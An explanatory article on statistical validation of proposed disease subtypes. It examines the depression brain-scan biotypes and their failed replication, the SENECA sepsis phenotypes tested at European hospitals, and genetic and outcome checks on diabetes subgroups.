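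The team also tested how well the scores generalized to new people. They divided the participants into ten groups, used nine to select connections and fit the weights, and applied those weights to the tenth. Over the ten rounds, the correlations in the held-out participants averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

The results were also fragile. When the team left out one participant and repeated everything from the selection step onward, the relationship between individual symptoms and the scores changed dramatically, and people moved between clusters. Drysdale and colleagues had also tested stability, but they had resampled only the final two scores, so their test could not detect instability in the earlier steps.

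Three clusters gave the best Calinski-Harabasz index (109) and silhouette (0.34). The team also simulated patients from a single bell-shaped distribution with no groups in it and clustered them in the same way. The simulated data often scored as well as the real data (p = 0.45 for the index and 0.19 for the silhouette). Dinga and colleagues concluded that the 2017 study, which had made no such comparison, gave insufficient evidence to prefer any number of biotypes over none.

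### How unrelated data can correlate at 0.99

The analysis had two faults that damaged the results in different ways. It used too many variables for the number of patients, and those variables were selected using the same symptom scores they were then tested against.

Suppose that brain connections had nothing to do with symptoms. With $n$ patients and $p$ connections, the best weighted sum of the connections would still account for an average of $p/(n-1)$ of the variation in any one symptom, purely by fitting noise. For 150 connections and 187 patients that is 150/186, or 0.81, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90. Canonical correlation analysis can do even better because it also chooses the weights for the $q$ symptoms. For large samples of unrelated data, the highest canonical correlation is approximately

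$$\rho\approx\sqrt{\alpha(1-\beta)}+\sqrt{\beta(1-\alpha)},\qquad \alpha=\frac{p}{n-1},\quad \beta=\frac{q}{n-1}.$$

The formula gives 0.99 for 150 connections and 17 symptoms, and also for the original study, which had 178 connections and 220 patients. Dinga and colleagues note that textbooks recommend between 10 and 42 people per variable for this method, and the biotype analysis had about 1.3.

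The number of variables explains the size of the correlations but not the p-values below 0.0001, since the conventional test accounts for the number of variables. That test is valid only if the variables were chosen without looking at the symptoms.

The selection step compared 37,675 connections with 17 symptoms, about 640,000 correlations in all, and kept the 150 connections with the strongest correlations. Even if the connections and symptoms were unrelated, in a sample of 187 people each selected connection would correlate with some symptom at roughly 0.27 or more, and an ordinary test of any one of them would give a p-value of about 0.0002. The canonical correlation analysis therefore started with variables already chosen to match these patients' symptoms, and its significance test did not account for that selection. Testing clusters on the variables used to form them is the same mistake.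 The shuffled analysis accounted for the selection by repeating it in every shuffle, so the null results were inflated in the same way as the real one.

### What the failed replication leaves open

Dinga and colleagues say that their study was not a direct replication. The original patients all had active depression that had resisted treatment. In the Dutch sample, 47 of the 187 participants had an anxiety disorder without depression, and on the depression scale 30% were not actively depressed when scanned and another 34% had only mild symptoms. The team reached similar conclusions after excluding the people with anxiety alone. The participants also rated their own symptoms, on a different scale from the one used in the original study. Correcting for differences between the four scanning sites may have removed some real effects, because severity varied from site to site. The team did not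 test the claim about magnetic stimulation.

When unrelated data typically give a canonical correlation of 0.99, a real relationship is very hard to detect. Mihalik and colleagues suspect that this, more than the milder illness, is why Dinga and colleagues found nothing significant. The p-value of 0.64 means that the method couldn't support the original claim, but it is only weak evidence against a link between brain connections and symptoms.

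The 92 extra patients are better evidence that scans and symptoms are related. Dinga and colleagues accept that if scans and symptoms were unrelated, each biotype's symptoms in the new patients could not have resembled those in the original patients. But this does not show that the biotypes are distinct categories, because four groups made by dividing a continuum would pass the same check.

The link to treatment has a similar weakness. Mihalik and colleagues point out that if connectivity is related to the response to stimulation, even unstable clusters can differ in their response rates. If the chance of improvement rises steadily along one of the brain scores, any division of that score into high and low will give one group a better response rate. The difference between 33 of 40 and 4 of 16 could therefore be real even if there are not four kinds of depression.

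### The original group's revised method

In 2019, Grosenick, Liston and others from the original group reanalysed the same 220 patients with a version of the method that penalises large weights, a technique called regularisation. To fit noise, an analysis with many overlapping variables tends to need big positive and negative weights that nearly cancel. The penalty discourages this. Regularised canonical correlation analysis finds

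$$\max_{a,b}\ \frac{a^\top S_{xy}\,b}{\sqrt{(a^\top S_{xx}a+\lambda_x\lVert a\rVert^2)\,(b^\top S_{yy}b+\lambda_y\lVert b\rVert^2)}},$$

where $S_{xy}$ holds the covariances between connections and symptoms, $S_{xx}$ and $S_{yy}$ hold those within each set, and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ set the strength of the penalty. With both at zero, this is the ordinary method.

Mihalik and colleagues report that regularisation raised the typical correlation in held-out patients from about 0 to 0.85. The correlation of about 0 came from the original patients, so the 2017 method did not carry over to new people even within its own severely ill sample. The milder illness in the Dutch sample therefore can't be the whole explanation. The correlation of 0.85 is high, but such a figure is trustworthy only if the analyst also selects the connections without using the held-out patients. The reanalysis did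 not settle whether the original scores or clusters could be reproduced.

The group's next study was stronger. In *Assessing the Generalizability and Stability of Biologically Based Subtypes of Depression*, a 2022 conference report, Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues applied the regularised method to 328 patients from a single site, with extra questions about anxiety and loss of pleasure. They used separate data to fit the weights, choose the penalties and test the result. Three dimensions linking brain and symptoms, one involving depressed mood, one loss of pleasure and one insomnia, did better than shuffled data (p < 0.05). Hierarchical clustering then gave four subtypes, which also passed a permutation test. The subtypes differed in their response to magnetic stimulation, and those with less loss of pleasure responded best. The group published the full study in 2024 as *Dimensional and Categorical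 Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity*.

This answers the main statistical objection to the 2017 paper and is the best evidence so far that scans and depressive symptoms vary together along a few dimensions. It doesn't confirm the original biotypes. The new analysis also produced four groups, but it had three dimensions instead of two, and anxiety no longer defined one of them, so the groups aren't necessarily the same. Passing a permutation test also doesn't rule out that patients lie along a skewed or flat continuum rather than in separate groups.

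### Running the analysis 1,200 ways

Dunlop and colleagues and Dinga and colleagues each followed essentially one procedure. An alternative is specification-curve analysis, which tries every reasonable procedure to see whether the answers agree. *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis* (Beijers, van Loo and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to blood tests instead of brain scans. Using 31 proteins measured in 688 patients with depression, the researchers ran 1,200 cluster analyses, each with a different combination of algorithm, distance measure and index for choosing the number of groups. Unlike many such studies, theirs allowed for the possibility that the patients formed a single group.

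The most common result was one group, but the number of groups depended heavily on the algorithm. Single-linkage clustering and two related methods always returned one group, while k-means did so in only 5 of 150 analyses. Analyses that found two groups often divided the patients differently. The two most common divisions matched for 56.8% of patients, compared with about 50% expected for two unrelated splits into equal halves.

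Beijers and colleagues ran the same 1,200 analyses on 500 random datasets and got results much like those for the real patients. The random datasets had no correlations between proteins, so the real data should easily have given better results.

However, the method can miss groups that exist. The team had picked the 31 proteins because their average levels differed between depressed and healthy people, yet the analysis still didn't find two groups when 426 healthy people were added to the data. In simulations with two clean, well-separated groups, 65.5% of the analyses found two. With overlap, outliers and irrelevant variables added, only 19.1% did, and with five groups the figure fell to 2.1%. The study is good evidence that a single cluster analysis of blood proteins can't be trusted, but weaker evidence that depression has no biological subtypes. Most of the people in Dinga and colleagues'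 sample came from the same Dutch cohort, so the two negative results are not entirely independent.

### Biotypes from brain circuits and from vision

Later studies have generally started with fewer variables and tested whether the data contain groups at all. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used scans of 801 people with depression or related anxiety disorders, 95% of whom were taking no antidepressant. It used 41 measures from six brain circuits that earlier research had implicated in these disorders, rather than searching through tens of thousands of connections. Some measures were taken at rest and others during tasks, such as looking at emotional faces or holding back a button press.

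The researchers settled on six biotypes, partly because a division into six included a group that their theory had predicted. One biotype had unusually strong connections within resting circuits, and another had an overactive circuit for cognitive control. The smallest biotype had 15 members. Another, with 44 members, had no marked abnormality.

Using a test from Dinga and colleagues, the team found that the patients clustered more strongly than data simulated from a single bell-shaped distribution (p = 0.016). But the average silhouette was 0.065, so a typical patient was barely closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. When the team removed a random 20% of participants and clustered the rest, the adjusted Rand index between the new groups and the old was 0.35. Tozzi and colleagues call this good stability, which seems generous given that identical groups would score 1.

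They also clustered the same people using three sets of brain measures from earlier biotype studies, including whole-brain connectivity at rest. None of the three did better than the null model, even though one gave a silhouette score 0.155 higher than the team's own measures did.

The treatment results are only suggestive. Of the patients with an overactive control circuit who took the antidepressant venlafaxine, 64% responded, a better result than in the other biotypes. But 90% of the treatment comparisons involved fewer than ten people, too few for the team to repeat the comparisons in separate halves of the data. Tozzi and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether patients do better when their treatment is chosen by biotype.

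The B-SMART-fMRI trial was a partial test of the biotypes. It followed veterans with treatment-resistant depression through a course of magnetic stimulation and divided them by the strength of one connection in the cognitive control circuit. In an interim analysis of 43 veterans, the 26 with a weak connection showed improvement in both that connection and their performance on a test of self-control after about five sessions. The 17 with a normal connection showed no significant change.

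The trial had no control group. Every veteran received stimulation, and the healthy volunteers only provided a norm for the scans. This matters because people selected for low scores tend to score higher the next time, even without treatment. If scores on two scans correlate at 0.5, a group that averages one standard deviation below the mean on the first scan will average only half a standard deviation below it on the second. The same effect should have lowered the normal group's scores. They did not fall significantly, but 17 people are too few to rule the effect out. The division also did not help predict relief from depression, which eased to a similar degree in both groups.

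The cut-off was the healthy average, and about half of healthy people would fall below it. It may turn out to be a useful threshold, but the trial gives no reason to think that the veterans on either side of it have different illnesses.

In *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped patients using a visual test rather than brain scans. They measured how long 272 patients needed to see a moving pattern before they could judge its direction, and how much this varied from trial to trial. K-means clustering divided the patients into 67 with impaired perception and 205 who performed like healthy people. In 63 other patients, tested at a different site with different equipment, a fresh clustering again put about a quarter in the impaired group (27.0%, against 24.6% in the first sample). Both clusterings beat a null model based on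 a bell-shaped distribution, and the groups barely changed when the team left out a fifth of the patients.

That work is careful by the standards of this literature, and its replication is much cleaner than any for the brain-scan biotypes. But the two groups may not be distinct.

Viewing times usually have a long upper tail. K-means would tend to separate that tail into its own cluster in every sample, and a bell-shaped null model would not reproduce it. The impaired group did score worse on cognitive symptoms in both samples, but the difference in the larger sample was only about 0.3 standard deviations.

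### Dimensions or groups

None of these studies has shown that depression divides into separate types. The four biotypes proposed in 2017 have the least support as discrete groups, because the same analysis would have produced similar results from noise. Dimensions have more support, mainly from Dunlop and colleagues' results in held-out patients, but those results come from the group that proposed the biotypes, and other groups need to confirm them. Hannon, Jarukasemkit and colleagues (2025) wrote that the search for subtypes of depression had not yet led to a consensus.

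This approach may have missed better subtypes. Drysdale and colleagues kept only the connections that track symptoms, so they could not separate patients who have the same symptoms for different reasons. *Parsing Clinical and Neurobiological Sources of Heterogeneity in Depression* (2025) reports subgroups of this kind. They differed in cognition, but only brain imaging could distinguish them.

Dinga and colleagues argue that dividing a dimension into groups loses information that is useful for choosing a treatment. Suppose 80% of patients in one biotype respond to stimulation and 20% in the neighbouring biotype do. Two patients with nearly identical scans, on either side of the border, would then receive forecasts of 80% and 20%. If the chance of response changes smoothly along the dimension, a forecast based on patients' scores will be more accurate. Mihalik and colleagues suggest testing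 this by comparing how well groups and dimensions predict the same outcomes.

A doctor still needs a cut-off to decide whether to offer the treatment, but a cut-off on a continuous score can change as evidence accumulates, as the threshold for high blood pressure has.

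## Finding the same groups in new patients: the sepsis phenotypes

Researchers can check a set of subtypes on new patients in two ways, which Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021) call result-based and method-based validation in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*. In result-based validation, researchers keep the original centroids and assign each new patient to the nearest one. In method-based validation, they cluster the new patients from scratch and see whether the same groups emerge. Authors often don't say which they mean, even though reusing the centroids is a much easier test to pass.

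Assigning new patients to the nearest original centroid always reproduces the original groups, because every patient has a nearest centroid. If k-means has split a single bell curve of inflammation scores in half, the new patients in the upper half will again be more inflamed, and perhaps more likely to die, even though the data contain no distinct groups.

Reusing the centroids still helps a hospital that plans to label its patients with existing subtypes, by showing whether the labels predict anything there. But only clustering the new patients from scratch can show that the groups would have emerged without the original study.

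When researchers cluster patients at a new hospital from scratch, "group 1" there need not correspond to "group 1" at the old hospital. Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix suggest labelling the new patients twice, once using the old centroids and once using the new clustering, and then measuring how well the two sets of labels agree.

### Measuring agreement between two groupings

Suppose a hospital labels 100 new patients in both ways, with two groups each time:

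| | New group 1 | New group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to old centroid A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Nearest to old centroid B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If A corresponds to 1 and B to 2, the two labels agree for 70 patients. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. With unrelated groupings of these sizes, a share of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.50, would agree. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $p_e$, as a fraction of the most it could:

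$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.70-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.40.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Someone must first match the groups correctly, because matching A to 2 and B to 1 would give −0.40 for the same patients.

The adjusted Rand index avoids the matching by counting pairs of patients. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number in each cell of the table, $a_i$ the row totals, $b_j$ the column totals and $n$ the number of patients. Then

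$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-AB/N}{\tfrac12(A+B)-AB/N},$$

$$S=\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\quad A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2},\quad B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2},\quad N=\binom{n}{2}.$$

The 100 patients form 4,950 pairs ($N$). The old centroids put 2,450 of these pairs together ($A$), the new clustering puts 2,550 together ($B$), and 1,450 are together in both ($S$). Chance alone would give about 1,262. The index is therefore (1,450 − 1,262)/(2,500 − 1,262), or 0.15.

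The same table gives 70% agreement, a kappa of 0.40 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.15. The index is lower because moving one patient to another group changes that patient's pairing with dozens of others. A low value therefore means that many patients would change groups, though the two groupings may still be related.

### How the SENECA study found four groups

The best-known sepsis subtypes come from the SENECA project (Sepsis Endotyping in Emergency Care), which Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) describe in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*. The team used records of 20,189 sepsis cases from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2010 and 2012. Some patients appear more than once, so the records cover about 16,500 people.

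For each case, the team used the most abnormal value from the first six hours in hospital for 29 variables, including age, blood pressure, temperature and common blood tests. They filled in missing values by multiple imputation, then grouped the cases using consensus clustering with k-means. They chose four groups because the heat map showed clear blocks, patients within a group had high consensus values, and five or six groups added little.

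| Group | Share of cases | Typical patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 33% | Few abnormal tests, little organ damage | 2% |
| β | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, poor kidney function | 5% |
| γ | 27% | More inflammation, higher temperature, low albumin | 15% |
| δ | 13% | High lactate, low blood pressure, liver damage | 32% |

The reasons for choosing four groups mostly concern stability, but clustering can also produce stable groups from data that vary along a continuum. The paper does not describe a comparison with null data.

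Seymour and colleagues checked their result in many other ways. Latent class analysis also favoured four groups. The result changed little when they dropped the variables with the most missing values or used data from the first 12 hours instead of the first six. The groups did not simply reproduce standard severity scores or the site of infection. The team also compared 27 blood proteins that they had not used in the clustering, and 23 differed between the groups in at least one of four studies. The median level of interleukin-6, an inflammatory signal, was three to eight times higher in δ than in α.

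The team used both kinds of validation on new patients. They assigned 583 people with pneumonia and 4,737 participants in three sepsis trials to the original centroids, and found all four groups with similar characteristics. Assigning patients to existing centroids partly guarantees that result. As a harder test, they clustered 43,086 cases from 2013 and 2014 from scratch, and again got four groups, with sizes and averages similar to the original ones. But these cases came from the same 12 hospitals, where doctors presumably ordered and recorded tests in much the same way.

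The death rates also cast doubt on that second clustering. In the original cases, 5% of α patients, 13% of β, 24% of γ and 40% of δ died within 28 days. In the later cases, the figures were 9%, 11%, 9% and 29%. Overall mortality fell from about 17% to 12% between the two periods, but that can't explain why mortality nearly doubled in α and fell by more than half in γ. The two groups called γ may have contained rather different patients. The paper compares the groups' sizes and average characteristics, which would not necessarily reveal such a difference.

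Demerle, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective validation of clinical sepsis phenotypes*, later assigned 549 new patients at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals to the published centroids. They placed 27% in α and 25% in β, close to the original shares. Despite its title, the study again tested the labels. Because it assigned patients to existing groups, it could not have shown that the groups fail to re-emerge.

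### How the mix of patients could change a trial's result

Seymour and colleagues wanted to know whether the groups might explain why sepsis trials so often disagree. A trial reports an average effect, which depends on who enrols:

$$\Delta=\sum_g w_g\Delta_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of participants in group $g$ and $\Delta_g$ is the treatment's effect in that group. Imagine a treatment that lowers deaths by 4 percentage points in α, raises them by 8 in δ and does nothing in the other two groups. A trial with 40% α and 10% δ would find 0.8 points fewer deaths. One with 20% α and 40% δ would find 2.4 points more.

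To see how much this could matter, the team drew new samples of participants from the data for each of three real trials, changing only the proportions of the four groups. They did this 10,000 times for each scenario.

The results changed most in simulations of ProCESS, a trial of early goal-directed therapy, an intensive protocol for treating septic shock. With the trial's actual mix of patients, none of the simulations showed a benefit, 85% showed no difference and 15% showed harm. The proportion showing a benefit rose to 35% when α patients were the majority, and the proportion showing harm rose to more than 60% when δ patients made up half. In a trial of the drug eritoran, raising the share of δ patients from 14% to 44% increased the proportion of simulations showing harm from 9% to 29%. In a trial of activated protein C, 82% of simulations favoured the drug with the actual mix, but half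 showed no difference when α patients were the majority.

The simulation reuses the same participants, so if δ patients did badly on a drug by chance, adding more copies of them makes the drug look harmful. In a standard test, the treatment effect differed significantly between groups only in ProCESS, and the team did not correct for the number of tests. The eritoran and activated protein C results could therefore be mostly due to chance.

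For ProCESS, the simulated results changed less when the team varied the mix of severity scores than when it varied the mix of groups, which is some evidence that the groups carry information beyond severity. Even for ProCESS, the simulation shows only that the mix could matter if the measured differences in treatment effect are real. It would produce similar results if the treatment effect varied smoothly from patient to patient rather than between distinct groups.

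### The same analysis in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo

In June 2026, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues published *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, the first attempt to repeat the whole SENECA procedure on independent patients. They used 48,246 emergency admissions for sepsis at university hospitals in three countries.

They copied the original methods closely, using the same entry criteria and data transformations, 11 imputed datasets, and consensus clustering with k-means set to four groups. Stockholm and Oxford had equivalents of all 29 variables, and Oslo had 26. The hospitals did not record immature neutrophils (a type of white blood cell), so the team used the percentage of all neutrophils instead. They combined the results from all 11 datasets, while the SENECA team seems to have used one.

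Each patient then received one label from the SENECA centroids and another from the clustering at their own hospital.

| Hospital | Admissions | Cohen's kappa | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 30,865 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Oxford | 15,575 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Oslo | 1,806 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Given the sizes of the groups, these kappas mean that about 52% to 56% of patients received matching labels, compared with the 27% to 29% expected by chance. The two sets of groups are clearly related, but almost half of the patients received different labels.

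A study that only reused the centroids would have missed this. The SENECA centroids divided the Stockholm patients into 34% α, 26% β, 28% γ and 12% δ, compared with 33%, 27%, 27% and 13% in Pennsylvania. The figures for Oxford and Oslo were within about a percentage point of Stockholm's. This looks like an almost perfect replication, partly because each hospital rescaled its own data, so its average patient was always in the same place relative to the centroids, however ill that patient was.

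The groups from the new clusterings only partly matched the original phenotypes. All three hospitals had a group of older patients with poor kidney function, much like β but with more inflammation. Stockholm and Oxford each had a group with liver damage and high lactate, similar to δ. No hospital had a group that matched γ, whose typical features were spread over several groups.

Stockholm and Oxford instead had a group of younger patients with very low blood counts. In Stockholm their median white cell count was 0.7 billion per litre, compared with 12 billion for all patients. Counts that low are typical of people having chemotherapy or treatment for blood cancer, so whether this group appears may depend on which patients a hospital treats. In Oslo, patients in the most distinctive group had reduced consciousness.

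Yoon and colleagues conclude that there was also little consistency between their own three sites. This is fair for Oslo, but it understates the match between Stockholm and Oxford. When they labelled the Stockholm patients with the Oxford centroids, the adjusted Rand index was 0.57, about twice the value for SENECA. Clustering patients from two hospitals in different countries can apparently produce fairly similar groups, though these were not the groups SENECA had found.

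### Deaths differed between groups even when the members changed

Yoon and colleagues compare their death rates with SENECA's 2%, 5%, 15% and 32%, which they describe as 28-day rates. The SENECA paper reports those figures as deaths in hospital at any time, and its 28-day rates are higher. The table gives both sets of SENECA rates. The team matched each hospital's own groups, numbered 1 to 4, with α to δ, and the table's columns follow that matching.

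| Patients and groups | α or 1 | β or 2 | γ or 3 | δ or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENECA, deaths in hospital | 2% | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| SENECA, deaths within 28 days | 5% | 13% | 24% | 40% |
| Stockholm, SENECA centroids | 5% | 13% | 19% | 33% |
| Oxford, SENECA centroids | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Oslo, SENECA centroids | 10% | 19% | 18% | 44% |
| Stockholm, own groups | 8% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
| Oxford, own groups | 9% | 15% | 9% | 14% |
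| Oslo, own groups | 9% | 25% | 30% | 35% |

Patients nearest to the δ centroid had the highest death rate at every hospital, and in Stockholm the four rates are close to the original ones. The SENECA groups therefore separated patients by risk quite well at the new hospitals. But the hospitals' own groups also differed in mortality, from 8% to 25% in Stockholm and from 9% to 35% in Oslo, even though their members were very different. Any division that partly separates sicker patients from healthier ones will produce different death rates, so a spread in death rates can't show that two hospitals have found the same groups.

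In Stockholm, 19% of the patients nearest to the γ centroid died within 28 days, compared with 8% of those in the hospital's own third group. A trial that recruited "γ patients" would therefore enrol people with very different risks depending on which definition it used.

It seemed paradoxical to Yoon and colleagues that SENECA's groups had held up in the pneumonia and drug trial patients, who differed more from the original patients than Yoon's own patients did. The groups probably held up because Seymour and colleagues reused the original centroids for those patients, and so never tested whether the groups would emerge again.

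The SENECA team shared its models for the new study and does not appear to have published a reply. Researchers have also assigned intensive-care patients from four cohorts to the SENECA groups (*Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis*, 2025).

### Why the groups might not have returned

The clustering itself may be unstable, because k-means starts from random centres. Yoon and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, along with the method's tendency to find compact, rounded groups, which real patients may not form. A team could measure the instability by splitting the Stockholm patients in half at random, clustering each half and comparing the results. If the halves agreed no better than Stockholm and SENECA do, instability would be enough to explain the mismatch without any differences between countries. Yoon and colleagues do not report such a comparison.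 Instability is probably not the full explanation, because a purely erratic method would not have produced the match of 0.57 between Stockholm and Oxford.

Missing data are a more plausible explanation. In SENECA, more than 20% of the values were missing for 21 of the 29 variables, and more than half were missing for 12 of them. More than 20% were missing for 13 variables in the Stockholm data and 8 in the Oxford data. Imputation predicts a missing result from the patient's other results, so if few patients had a test, its values mostly repeat information from other variables. Which results are missing also depends on when each hospital's doctors order the test.

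The Oxford data contain a likely example. The hospital's fourth group was tied most closely to AST, a liver enzyme. The median AST level was 49 units per litre in the summary of Oxford's patients but 27 after imputation. This suggests that many patients never had the test and that doctors ordered it mainly for those with suspected liver trouble.

Seymour and colleagues found that their groups barely changed when they dropped the variables with the most gaps, but that test used the same hospitals. Oslo had the most complete records of the four datasets and matched SENECA no better than Oxford did, but gaps in the Pennsylvania records could still have lowered the agreement. A better test would be to cluster all four datasets again using only variables recorded for nearly every patient, such as pulse, blood pressure and creatinine. If agreement rose sharply, missing values probably caused the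 earlier mismatch.

Patients may also reach hospital at different stages of the same illness. Sepsis can change within hours, and both studies took a single snapshot of each patient. Someone who arrives early with a fever might look like a γ patient, but half a day later, with low blood pressure and rising lactate, the same person might look like a δ patient. The patients do seem to have differed somewhat between hospitals. The average score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully alert), was 11.4 in SENECA and 14 at all three European sites. The Oslo data covered only patients whom an emergency response team met on arrival.

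Yoon and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which subtypes from emergency departments failed to reproduce even within a single site, partly for this reason. To test the idea, researchers would need to record when symptoms began and compare patients at the same point in their illness. Another approach is to group patients by how their measurements change over time. *Prospective Validation of Sepsis Subphenotypes Derived from Vital Sign Trajectories* describes a study of four such groups at six Atlanta hospitals in late 2025. The study applied an existing algorithm to new patients, so it also doesn't show whether clustering those patients from scratch would produce the same groups.

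Four could be the wrong number of groups. Yoon and colleagues considered only four because they wanted to repeat the original method. *Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data* reports only two groups among patients in the ProCESS trial. The smaller one, with 88 patients, resembled δ in its high lactate, low platelets and poor outcomes. If δ-like patients are the only distinct group, an algorithm told to find four would have to divide everyone else arbitrarily, and it would divide them differently at different hospitals.

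The European results partly support this idea, since a group with liver damage and high lactate reappeared in Stockholm and Oxford. Repeating the comparison with two, three, five and six groups would test it properly. If there is a right number of groups, it should produce clearly better agreement between hospitals than the other numbers do.

The remaining possibility is that sepsis has no discrete groups of this kind. Imagine that patients form a single round cloud when plotted on two measurements, and that an algorithm cuts the cloud into quarters, like a pie. The cuts are equally good at any angle. If a second hospital's cuts are turned by 45 degrees, half of the patients stay in the matching quarter and half move to the next. Kappa and the adjusted Rand index are then both 0.33, not far from the values for sepsis. Each quarter could still have its own typical symptoms and death rate.

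Some measurements vary more than others among real patients, so clustering would tend to divide patients by whichever measurements vary most at a given hospital. That fits what happened with blood counts in Stockholm and Oxford and with consciousness in Oslo. This is probably the best single explanation of the results so far, but nobody has tested it directly on these data. Some researchers already prefer to describe sepsis by continuous axes rather than separate groups.

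*Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) lists several kinds of evidence for a clustering, including outside information, tests for structure, scores such as the silhouette, and stability. A good deal of outside information supports the SENECA groups, and Yoon and colleagues have now supplied strong evidence about their stability across hospitals, but a test for structure is still missing. A team could simulate null data for each hospital, run the whole procedure on them and calculate the adjusted Rand index between the simulated hospitals. If the simulated hospitals agreed as well as the real ones, there would be no reason to think that distinct kinds of sepsis caused the partial match between Pennsylvania and Europe.

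Yoon and colleagues suggest that researchers keep using routine hospital data, but with better statistical validation and methods that follow patients over time. They are wary of the popular alternative of adding genetic and other molecular measurements, because each added variable gives an algorithm more ways to divide the same patients and makes the result harder to validate.

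## Checking a category against causes, genes and outcomes it was not built from

A group that appears in every hospital can still be an arbitrary slice of a continuum, so researchers also check it against external validators. These are usually genes, tissue samples, complications or deaths that were not used to create the category. If an algorithm sorts patients by their blood tests alone and the groups also differ genetically, they probably reflect something about the patients and not just a quirk of the method, though it is harder to work out what.

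### Why different death rates show so little

Data on deaths and complications are the easiest to collect but usually the weakest evidence for a category, because almost any grouping of patients partly separates mild cases from severe ones, as the various sepsis groupings did.

Two groups of patients can have different death rates just because one contains more severe cases. Suppose 5% of patients with a mild form of an illness die, and 30% of those with a severe form. An algorithm produces group A, in which 80% of patients are mild cases, and group B, in which 20% are. Then 10% of group A die and 25% of group B, and a paper could truthfully report that patients in group B are two and a half times as likely to die. But in both groups the death rate is 5% among mild cases and 30% among severe cases, so a doctor who already knows how severe a patient's illness is learns nothing more about the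 risk of death from the patient's group.

Researchers usually make this comparison with a regression model such as

$$\text{risk}=\beta_0+\beta_1 s+\gamma_g,$$

where $s$ is severity and $\gamma_g$ is whatever group $g$ adds. If $\gamma_g$ is the same for every group, the groups add nothing. This adjustment can go too far, though. If the process that defines a subtype had already damaged the kidneys before diagnosis, adjusting for kidney function at diagnosis would remove part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

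Comparing outcomes is more informative when different groups do worst on different ones. Groups that differ only in severity should keep the same order whatever the researchers measure. If one group has the most eye damage and another has the most kidney damage, at least two things must vary between patients. Those things could still vary continuously, with no gaps between the groups.

### Stronger evidence from genes, mechanisms and prediction

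Inherited genes are an attractive check on a new category because neither the illness nor its treatment can change them. But splitting a continuous trait into two groups can also produce a genetic difference between them. For example, a variant might make up 30% of the copies of a gene in the population, with each copy adding a tenth of a standard deviation to height. If researchers divide people at the median height, the variant will make up about 31.7% of the copies in the taller half and 28.3% in the shorter half. With 2,000 people in each half, that difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.001), even though tall and short people are not two natural types.

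Genetic evidence is therefore stronger when the genes do more than influence the variables that formed the groups, and stronger still when it reveals a mechanism. Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, point to neonatal diabetes as a success of this kind. In some infants, a mutation keeps a potassium channel open, which causes diabetes by preventing the pancreas from releasing insulin. Sulfonylurea tablets close the channel, so many of these patients can stop injecting insulin. A genetic test can identify them because a person either has the mutation or does not.

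A third kind of evidence is that the groups predict an outcome better than the measurements do. This test is demanding because an algorithm calculates a patient's group from those measurements, so the group can't contain information that the measurements lack. With enough data, a flexible model that uses the measurements directly will predict any outcome at least as well as the groups do. The groups can do better only when there are too few patients to fit such a model, or when the model fitted to the measurements has the wrong shape, such as a straight line where the risk jumps.

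### Five groups of diabetes patients

Researchers have applied these tests most thoroughly to diabetes. Type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, is fairly well defined. Type 2 covers most other cases, and its patients differ a great deal. Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, clustered 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in southern Sweden using six variables:

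- antibodies against an enzyme in the insulin-producing cells
- age at diagnosis
- body mass index (BMI)
- HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months
- an estimate of how much insulin the patient produces
- an estimate of how strongly the patient's body resists insulin

| Group | Share | Typical patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | Antibodies present, young, fairly thin, high blood sugar |
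| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | Similar, but without the antibodies |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | High BMI, strong resistance to insulin |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | High BMI, little resistance to insulin |
| Mild age-related | 39.1% | Older, with only modest abnormalities |

The first group largely matches type 1 diabetes and a related slow-onset form, so the new categories are the other four. The team put everyone with antibodies in the first group and ran k-means with k = 4 on the rest. It took the number of groups from another algorithm, which was limited to between 2 and 15 groups, so a single group was not a possible result.

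The outcomes were more informative. Over about four years, insulin-resistant patients developed moderately severe kidney disease at 3.3 times the rate of age-related patients, after adjustment for age and sex. In an older Swedish cohort, their rate of kidney failure was almost five times as high. Poor glucose control doesn't easily explain this, because the insulin-resistant patients had reasonably good blood sugar. Early eye damage was most common in the insulin-deficient group.

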